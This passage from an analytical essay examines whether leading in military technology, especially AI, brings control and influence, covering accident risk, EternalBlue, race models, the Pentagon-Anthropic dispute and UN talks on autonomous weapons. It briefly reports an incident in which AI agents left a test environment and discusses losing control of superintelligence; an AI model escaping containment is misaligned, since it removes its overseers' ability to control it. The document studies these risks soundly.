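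The evidence is better on influence over a treaty's text, because historians can compare what a government asked for with what it got. It suggests that a state should decide what it needs to keep before its armed forces come to depend on the weapon. The United States did this with lasers but not with landmines. Calling early for a landmine ban gained it little influence when it was not ready to accept one.

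## Can the leading state control its own systems?

A state that wins favourable rules for a weapon can still lose control of the weapon. It may go off by accident, behave in ways its builders didn't foresee, or be stolen. A leading state runs into these problems early, because it fields the technology before it can learn from others' mistakes. It may also handle them better, since it tends to have more money, more good engineers and, if its lead is long enough, more time. When private firms build the technology, the state has to control those firms too.

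### Danzig's argument

In the 2010s the Pentagon adopted a "third offset" strategy, which *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes as a pursuit of military superiority through AI, autonomous systems and closer teamwork between people and machines. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, former navy secretary Richard Danzig explained why he doubted that superiority would bring security.

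Danzig accepts that superior weapons help to deter attacks. But deterrence works by influencing an enemy's decision whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents, which nobody chooses. Having the best weapons therefore makes a state no safer from a faulty sensor, whether its own or a rival's.

Danzig's next premise is that AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are complex, new and hard for their users to understand, and that they interact with one another. He expects such technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the parts work together.

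The last premise is that new technologies nearly always spread soon after they are invented, often to states that care less about safety or spend less on it. Spread also increases the number of possible interactions between systems. If one state fields ten systems that can affect each other, it has 45 pairs to test. If five states field ten each, there are 1,225 pairs, and 1,000 of them involve systems from two different states, which neither state can properly test in advance.

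Danzig concludes that we should expect the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, though nobody can reliably estimate by how much. This follows if other states get the technology from American inventions. If rivals would have built it anyway at about the same time, American restraint would prevent far fewer accidents. The premise that American inventions spread to other states is also too strong for weapons as hard to copy as stealth aircraft, though it is much closer to the truth for software.

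Officials often reply that a human will remain "in the loop" and approve any use of force. Danzig thinks this safeguard is weak and getting weaker, because the human usually depends on machines for the facts. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he gave the example of a president with 30 minutes to respond to a reported nuclear attack. No person has seen the missiles. Satellites have detected something, and computer models that the president probably doesn't understand have interpreted it. The president can still usefully ask whether an attack makes sense at that moment, but has no independent way to check the warning.

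### Accidents with older technologies

Danzig draws his evidence mainly from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) takes examples from his work and other sources. One is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The United States led the world in nuclear physics at the time, but the bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they thought would be inert took part in the reaction. The fallout contaminated more than 600 people.

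In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs, neither of which detonated. Danzig's critics could fairly cite this accident too, since the safety devices worked. But one of the bombs went through most of its arming steps, so the margin of safety was small.

Aviation accidents show how people and automation can fail together. In 2009 a minor sensor fault caused the autopilot of Air France flight 447 to disconnect. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as an enemy missile. Its operators did not override the computer in time, and both crewmen died. The army then ordered Patriot batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on,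 killing a US Navy pilot.

The Patriot case fits especially poorly with the view that a lead makes a state careful. Iraq's air force didn't fly during the invasion, so the United States had complete air superiority, but Patriot crews still believed they had only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

Danzig also cites the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914 the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without attacking France, and his generals told him that changing the railway timetables would throw the army into chaos. The head of the army's railway division later insisted that he could have changed them. If he was right, the generals did not know what their own system could do, which fits Danzig's point about opaque systems at least as well as the usual version of the story.

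### Danzig's remedies and later views

Danzig wants the American armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems that fail gently and recover quickly. He does not propose giving up on superiority. He thinks planning for accidents has to happen at the design stage. Governments and companies came to depend on insecure computer networks before they tried to secure them, and by then securing them was extremely expensive and perhaps impossible.

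Some of the safeguards are technical, such as a built-in off switch. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was programmed to stop spreading after a set date. Other safeguards are questions to ask before a project starts. Danzig reproduces a checklist by Jason Matheny, who at the time ran IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its questions include how long a rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, whether the United States would regret the project if the results leaked, and how foreign spies might misread it.

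Danzig also wants the United States to help its opponents keep control of their weapons, because their accidents can harm Americans. He suggests shared reporting systems, joint emergency plans, norms and treaties. The same reasoning led American officials to tell the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons.

More recently, Danzig's *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025) urged officials to prepare much faster for AI's effects on cyber operations. He told ChinaTalk that AI automates both repairing software and attacking it. Whoever adopts a new model first can fix its own systems before others exploit them, or plant tools in an opponent's systems that may deter that opponent from attacking. He calls this advantage "significant but perishable" because other developers soon match the model.

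He still worries that if an AI system attacks an American network, officials may not know whether a government ordered the attack or lost control of the software, and they may retaliate for an accident. The two parts of his advice on speed carry different risks. Fixing one's own software quickly makes accidents and attacks less harmful, but tools built to break into other people's software can leak.

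### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, found a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files, and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The exploit could take over an unpatched computer through the network without its user doing anything. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

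In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and two other governments then used it in attacks that spread around the world.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
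| Date | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Who the United States blamed | North Korea | Russian military intelligence |
| Days since Microsoft's repair | 59 | 105 |
| Estimated total damage | About $4 billion, or up to $8 billion in some estimates | About $10 billion |
| Some of the losses | £92 million for England's health service | About $870 million for the drug company Merck and up to $300 million for the shipping company Maersk |

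WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the attack within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Russia also lost control of its own weapon, NotPetya, which had no such weakness. Russia hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, but it spread far beyond Ukraine and even hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

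The NSA does not bear all the blame for this damage, because the flaw was in Microsoft's software and someone else might have found it. Users who had installed the patch were safe from EternalBlue, but NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords. The damage totals are rough estimates because many companies never disclosed their losses.

The American lead in cyber operations produced several years of valuable intelligence. It also meant that the NSA knew about the flaw and could warn Microsoft before the leak. But it did not let the United States keep the tool to itself or influence how others used it. Anyone who copied the code had the whole weapon, as with an AI model. American companies and a close ally were among the main victims.

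Merely using a cyber weapon can let others copy it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after seeing the NSA use them.

An intelligence agency has to decide whether to keep each software flaw it finds secret or report it to the software's maker. Suppose a tool that exploits such a flaw, like EternalBlue, has a 5% chance of leaking each year, and a leak would cause $14 billion of damage. The expected damage is $700 million a year, so keeping the tool makes sense only if the intelligence it gathers is worth more than that. But if only a quarter of the damage would fall on the agency's own country, and the agency ignores the rest, it will keep the tool as long as the intelligence is worth more than $175 million a year.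 A state with many such tools can therefore impose large risks on other countries through decisions that look sensible at home.

### More testing and slower fielding

Defenders of leadership can reply that a lead gives a state time to be careful. A state that is two years ahead can spend a year testing its weapon and still field it first, which a state that is behind can't do. On this view, if someone is going to build a dangerous technology anyway, it is better for the builder to be a rich state that isn't in a hurry.

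*Machine Failing* (2024) gives this reply some support. It finds that senior procurement officials' and contractors' decisions about how to develop software were central to several military accidents and had made the operators likely to fail. A state with money and time can improve such decisions. For example, its engineers can watch soldiers use early versions of the software and change a confusing display before it causes a fatal accident.

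But the finding also shows that a lead doesn't produce good decisions by itself. The United States had the money to test the Patriot more thoroughly before 2003. Testing is also more limited for military systems than for products such as driverless cars, which companies can try out on real roads. An enemy tries things that the designers haven't thought of, so some systems will first meet their hardest conditions in battle.

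A leading state may also choose not to use its lead to take more time over safety. It may want to stay as far ahead as possible, or fear that a rival is closer than it seems. This choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and several researchers have tried to model this.

### A model in which the leader can spend its lead on safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states. Each state has a fixed level of capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. Its performance equals its capability minus its safety. Only the winner uses the technology. If the winner's safety is 0.8, there is an 80% chance that all goes well and a 20% chance of a disaster that hurts both states equally.

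The winner gets 1 if all goes well, and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. A disaster gives both 0. If η is close to 1, losing is almost as bad as a disaster. The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is low, luck matters a lot. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1, but 98% of the time if m is 20.

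The model is easiest to solve when both states know how far apart they are and m is so high that the better performer always wins. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and s the safety it chooses. The laggard could try to win by cutting its own safety, but winning with very low safety would probably cause a disaster, while losing gives it an expected payoff of (1 − η)s. It therefore won't cut its safety below (1 − η)s. The leader has to perform at least as well as the laggard would at that level, so its extra safety, s − (1 − η)s = ηs, can't exceed Δ. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/η, or full safety if Δ is larger than η.

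| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if enmity (η) is 0.5 | Chance of disaster if enmity (η) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

Here a larger lead always lowers the risk until it reaches zero. The leader uses its whole advantage for safety, as defenders of leadership hope. But the lead has to be large compared with the enmity. Against a bitter rival, an advantage of 0.3 still leaves a 67% chance of disaster.

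A leading state also has to know that it is ahead. If each state knows only its own capability, it decides how safe to be without knowing how far ahead or behind it is, and a state that wrongly thinks it is behind will take unnecessary risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, hoping that the United States would give up. American air force analysts believed them, and the United States hurried to build missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. The example is better evidence that false beliefs speed up a race than that they make weapons less safe.

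Luck makes the race safer in the model, because a state that gives up safety for performance can't be confident of winning. In most cases, risk rises with decisiveness (m), the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness about capabilities. In one simulation with high enmity, openness lowered the risk when m was below 6 and raised it when m was above 6. When m is 6, a state with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

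The result is also less reassuring if the losing state can cause a disaster during its own tests. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both invest less in safety. In a biological arms race, for example, a virus can escape from the losing state's laboratory, and a careful leader can do little about it.

### A model in which the laggard can gamble

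Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a competition in which a laggard can act before it has caught up. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, use a modest version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

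In this model, a lead lowers the risk if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The laggard holds back, because it can live with losing or has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. But if the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand. The leader may then rush too, partly to win before the laggard can cause a disaster. The shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, since it no longer needs to gamble.

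In the model, making a weapon safer can also make disaster more likely. Suppose a powerful weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, a weaker version has a 5% chance, and both states therefore choose the weaker one. Engineers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 12%. If that is low enough to tempt both states to use it, the chance of disaster from each use rises from 5% to 12%. Further improvements would make each use safer than before only once they brought the risk below 5%. This matters both for a leader that relies on its own testing and for one that offers safety help to its rivals.

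The two models give different results for close races mainly because they make different assumptions about what a laggard can do. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the laggard can't use the technology unless it wins, so the leader can keep it out of the race by staying just far enough ahead, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model the laggard can try an unsafe version at any time. In both models, enmity makes things worse, a very large lead is fairly safe, and a lead of a few months over a capable and hostile rival would be dangerous.

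In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that a leader's caution could encourage caution in others if they can see it. But the players were individuals in a game, and governments have more advisers and much more to lose.

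*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) extends the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that such a system would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its builders would be most likely to lose control of it. A state that believes it has to win the race should therefore also believe that winning is very dangerous. If all the leading states see this, each should prefer to hold back as long as the others do.

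The argument is persuasive for a government that accepts both beliefs. But a government would still want to race if it thought that fast progress was likely and its engineers could control the result, or that a moderate advantage would be enough to win a war. Even governments that accept the whole argument need a way to check that others are holding back, which is difficult when the technology is software.

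### Relying on private firms

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker that builds its own technology. The US government does not build the country's leading AI systems. It depends on a few companies that sell mostly to civilians, so its control of its own systems, including how they are tested, depends partly on people who don't work for it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026) examined how OpenAI agents had left a test environment that July. The incident shows that a leading developer's containment can fail.

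The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call the underlying problem the governor's dilemma. A ruler who lacks some ability relies on others who have it, and usually has to trade off their competence against control over them. More competent helpers have more other options and are harder to control, but tight control may make them less competent or cause them to leave.

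Danzig's example is the East India Company, which English merchants founded in 1600 under a royal charter. The charter let the Crown benefit from trade and conquest that it could not have paid for itself. Eventually the company had an army twice as large as the British government's. Parliament began to regulate the company seriously in 1773, but the government regained control only in 1858, when the Crown took over the company's rule of India after a huge rebellion.

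Danzig thinks a government should not let a company have a superintelligence that the government can't control, just as it should not let a private citizen have a larger army than its own. He prefers cooperation to regulation, with more government investment in the companies and more exchange of staff. But he told ChinaTalk that this also raises the question of who would restrain the government. He thinks one advantage of close cooperation is that a company can ask for reassurance about how the armed forces will use its models, which it would not find out if it simply sold them on the open market.

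### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and signed similar ones with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days. A company that accepted this language could not forbid any use that the law allowed.

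Anthropic agreed to most military uses of Claude but wanted to keep its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February Hegseth gave the company a few days to drop them. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, or to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage its systems. Anthropic refused to drop the bans.

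On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to switch. Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted all lawful uses, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance.

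The government's choice of punishment reflects how little power it had as a customer. Anthropic's revenue in February was running at about $14 billion a year, so losing the whole contract, worth about 1.4% of one year's sales, would hardly have hurt the company. The label was a much greater threat, because thousands of companies do business with the Pentagon and might have stopped using Claude as a precaution.

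Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably been punishing the company illegally for criticising it in public. She reasoned that if officials were worried about relying on Claude, they could simply have stopped using it. But the Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law, and on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that version while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, while other agencies could use its models.

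Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March that would limit both disputed uses and keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The court orders concerned the government's treatment of a supplier and did not decide who should set limits on military AI.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives, should decide how the armed forces fight, within laws that Congress makes and courts enforce. It also argues that a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to interpret its terms of use. Officials worried that a supplier might switch off or alter a model that troops depended on. They also said that they did not intend to conduct illegal surveillance or remove people from decisions about force, and that Pentagon rules already covered autonomous weapons.

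Anthropic based its case partly on what it knew about its product, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person and that selling them for this would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company denied that it could interfere with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. It had also offered a contract whose terms the government was free to refuse.

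Each side has a point about a different part of the decision. A supplier often knows better than its customer when a product will fail, so it has good reason to refuse to sell for some uses. It has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a country should allow, though it may be the only party objecting. The government has the better claim to set that limit, provided that Congress sets it and officials don't merely rely on gaps in old laws.

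The practical burden of the two limits, like that of the conditions on American drones, depended on how much the customer valued the forbidden uses and how good the next best product was. Officials said they didn't plan either use, so accepting the limits should have made little immediate difference. They were apparently willing to give up one of the best models available to keep a supplier from restricting what they might want to do later.

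Anthropic's refusal probably changed whose AI the Pentagon used more than what it could do with AI, because other companies were ready to take Anthropic's place. The leading American companies were too close in capability for one supplier's limits to constrain the Pentagon. A law would bind all the companies and the government.

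## How has the United States used its position in military AI?

Until 2024 the United States mostly used its position in military AI to promote restraint. It published the first national policy on autonomous weapons, gathered endorsements for a set of principles, and agreed with China that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 it refused to endorse a summit declaration that Britain and Canada signed, and it joined Russia in weakening a UN text. American companies were strong in AI in both periods, so the change probably had more to do with Washington's aims than with the size of its lead.

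### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Much of what the United States later asked of other states came from its own Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defence Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2013), which wanted a ban, described it as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 with changes that Human Rights Watch (2023) did not consider radical.

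The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off. These rules are in addition to the two rounds of approval by senior officials.

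The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. The "appropriate" judgement it calls for can mean deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an army colonel who said in 2021 that a person must approve each attack. The confusion continued in 2026, when a Pentagon official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human had always been "in the loop".

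The directive also has large exceptions. It does not cover cyber weapons or mines. Defences that shoot down missiles coming at a ship or base do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them, and the Pentagon can waive the review for an urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

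Semi-autonomous weapons can also skip the review. They may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected, but this limit can be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets. A programme manager who wants to avoid the senior review therefore has some room to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous.

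It's hard to tell how much the directive has restrained the Pentagon. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. The rule may have discouraged people from proposing risky weapons, or nobody may have had a weapon ready that needed the review. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive since, so outsiders can't say whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

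### Did other states copy the directive?

Before the directive was revised, Lauren Kahn argued in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* that it could serve as a model. She thought the Pentagon had shown how to regulate a technology before it matured, with rules more binding than ethical principles and more nuanced than a ban. But few governments had publicly followed it. Nearly ten years after Carter issued the directive, Kahn noted, it was still one of the only public national policies of its kind.

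The directive's vocabulary spread further than its procedures. CEBRI's *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* credits the directive with a strong influence on the international debate, and finds its new definition in a text that the United States submitted with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Even Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons in similar words. This is a form of influence because a definition determines which weapons a rule would cover. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition.

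Being the first to publish a definition of autonomous weapons probably mattered more than having the best technology. In 2012 governments had not yet begun formal talks on these weapons, and diplomats who needed a definition found one already in print. A country with a modest arms industry could have published one too, though fewer people might have read it.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration in February 2023, on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), American officials hoped to define irresponsible conduct in much more detail than the summit's statement did.

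The final version, which other governments endorsed in November 2023, has ten measures, many of which resemble the directive. They include testing throughout a system's life, senior review of high-consequence uses, and the ability to detect and avoid unintended behaviour. The final version leaves out the February draft's most specific limit, a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States may have gained signatures by dropping it.

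Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The State Department counted 47 later that month, and the White House counted 56 in October 2024. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic among the endorsers. Russia and China, whose armed forces worried Washington most, did not endorse it, so the declaration offered less reassurance about them than about the states that did.

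The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the work now seems to be dormant. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the training and advice that the United States offered under the declaration as work "previously done" that other governments could take over. A political commitment can fade like this without any state withdrawing from it. The endorsing states may still follow the ten measures, but now that the United States no longer organises meetings, they have less reason to show one another that they do.

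### Three summits

The REAIM summits give a rough measure of how many governments would put their names to general principles, with and without the United States.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed its text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

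The 2026 signatories included Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026). Support fell by about two fifths at the first summit where the United States declined to sign. American influence probably explains part of the drop, but delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. A government that depends on American protection might also follow Washington in signing or declining to sign, however good American AI is.

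China's record is harder to explain by US actions. The United States signed in both 2023 and 2024, but China, its main rival, endorsed the text in 2023 and refused in 2024.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden got President Xi Jinping to join him in affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had declined to endorse that principle at the Seoul summit two months earlier. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match them.

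This statement is the best example of the United States getting a direct rival to accept a limit on military AI. It also came close to what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended in 2021. But both governments had good reasons to want this limit anyway. A Chinese leader has little to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, and would be giving up personal authority over the most important decision in the state. The statement also included no means of verification.

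The statement in Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the text in Seoul had called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. A president could keep to the Lima statement while relying on software to report incoming missiles, the danger that Danzig described. Still, a shared statement gives officials something to refer to if one side later sees signs that the other is automating its launch procedures. The American lead might have helped to secure the statement if Chinese officials feared that the United States would automate first, but there is no public evidence that they had this fear.

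### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's policy on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Trump blamed earlier administrations for slowing adoption with bureaucracy, and accused competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. A few months after the dispute with Anthropic, he told agencies to ensure that no company could switch off or restrict an AI system that troops depended on.

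Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That is a fair description of its emphasis, but Trump still required military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and kept commanders accountable for lawful use. His memorandum differs more from Biden's in its approach to other states. Biden's officials had presented the American lead as a way to shape how everyone used AI. Trump asked diplomats to work with allies against threats from foreign AI, but treated the lead mainly as a way to win.

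Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the pace. Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that weaker testing could cause friendly-fire accidents or kill civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American access to their bases and airspace, and an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to bring this about. If he is right, the United States could lose influence over its allies by being careless with its weapons.

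Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons and that he had designed the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. He saw more value in a law that put humans at the centre of decisions to use force. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill moved in that direction. It would bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, write some of the directive's testing rules into law, and require appropriate human judgement in planning attacks, though without defining it.

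The Pentagon missed the deadline, at least in public. It had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and no revised text seems to have appeared since. Meanwhile, it has been reorganising to use more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It will also be an influential opponent in Washington of limits on the weapons it was created to use.

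### The September talks in Geneva

The deadline for the new directive fell a day before diplomats in Geneva were due to finish a draft on autonomous weapons. Experts from members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had spent three years on the non-binding text, which could become the basis of a treaty. Most governments at the meeting supported the draft. Diplomats told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington had formally asked at least six countries for support. According to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), Russia, India and Turkey were among the states that also preferred guidelines to a treaty.

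The Washington Post later pieced together the last day from documents and three people who knew about the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) describes its report in detail. The organisers turned off the cameras and asked outside observers to leave. American and Russian diplomats then spent about 15 hours changing the text. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

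Most of what they removed has a counterpart in American policy. The table compares the deletions with the 2023 directive and includes some that Human Rights Watch identified separately.

| What the two delegations removed | Closest American rule |
|---|---|
| Weapons must be predictable | Weapons must work as expected against an enemy who adapts |
| Weapons must be reliable | Testers must check an AI system's safety and effectiveness throughout its life |
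| Users must consider ethics | AI in weapons must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles |
| References to explaining and tracing what a system did | Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology |
| References to design and development | The directive covers both |
| Humans must review targets that AI identifies | None as specific |

Five of the six deletions therefore removed things the United States already asked of its own forces. This is odd for a state that thinks its rivals are less careful. If Russia and China test their weapons less thoroughly than the United States does, they would have to change more than the Pentagon would to follow an international text that calls for reliable weapons.

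There are a few possible explanations. The directive was under revision, so American diplomats may not have wanted to endorse rules that the Pentagon was about to loosen. They may also have feared that a lawyer could later use an undefined word such as "predictable" to argue that a useful weapon was illegal. Or they may have opposed any international rules on the subject. The State Department did not answer the Post's questions, so it's hard to choose between these explanations. The June memorandum makes the first a little less likely in the case of reliability, because Trump had just told the Pentagon to insist on reliability.

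The sixth deleted provision, on human review of targets, would have added something to American policy and was relevant to operations already under way. American forces reportedly used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran. Reviewing them all would have been possible. If each review took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working around the clock. Human review would be much harder for a drone that has lost radio contact and finds a target on its own. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly do this when Ukrainian jamming cuts its link to its operator. A strict rule on human review would have prohibited this ability, which makes such drones attractive to an army facing jamming.

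The surviving text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, and it restricts weapons that can't be used within the laws of war. But it refers to the laws of war rather than international law in general, so it leaves out human rights law, among other things.

### The November compromise

In November all the CCW's members met to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control. The United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement. The conference overran into Saturday 21 November before reaching a compromise.

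| | The seven states | The United States | The outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Start negotiating now | Five more years of work | Two more years of work |
| Legal force | Binding rules, as most supporters wanted | None | Undecided |

Government experts now have until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible agreement. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to commit to a binding agreement by the end of the year. Campaigners complained that the two years would let armies field the weapons before any agreement is reached.

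The United States prevented the conference from committing to a treaty, against a large majority, but it did not get what it had proposed. The timetable was shorter than it wanted, and the conference did not rule out a treaty. Ninety-eight states had said they were open to a binding protocol, and 163, about 84% of the UN's members, had backed a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee. If governments had decided by vote in Geneva, the American position would almost certainly have lost.

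### Did the American lead matter in Geneva?

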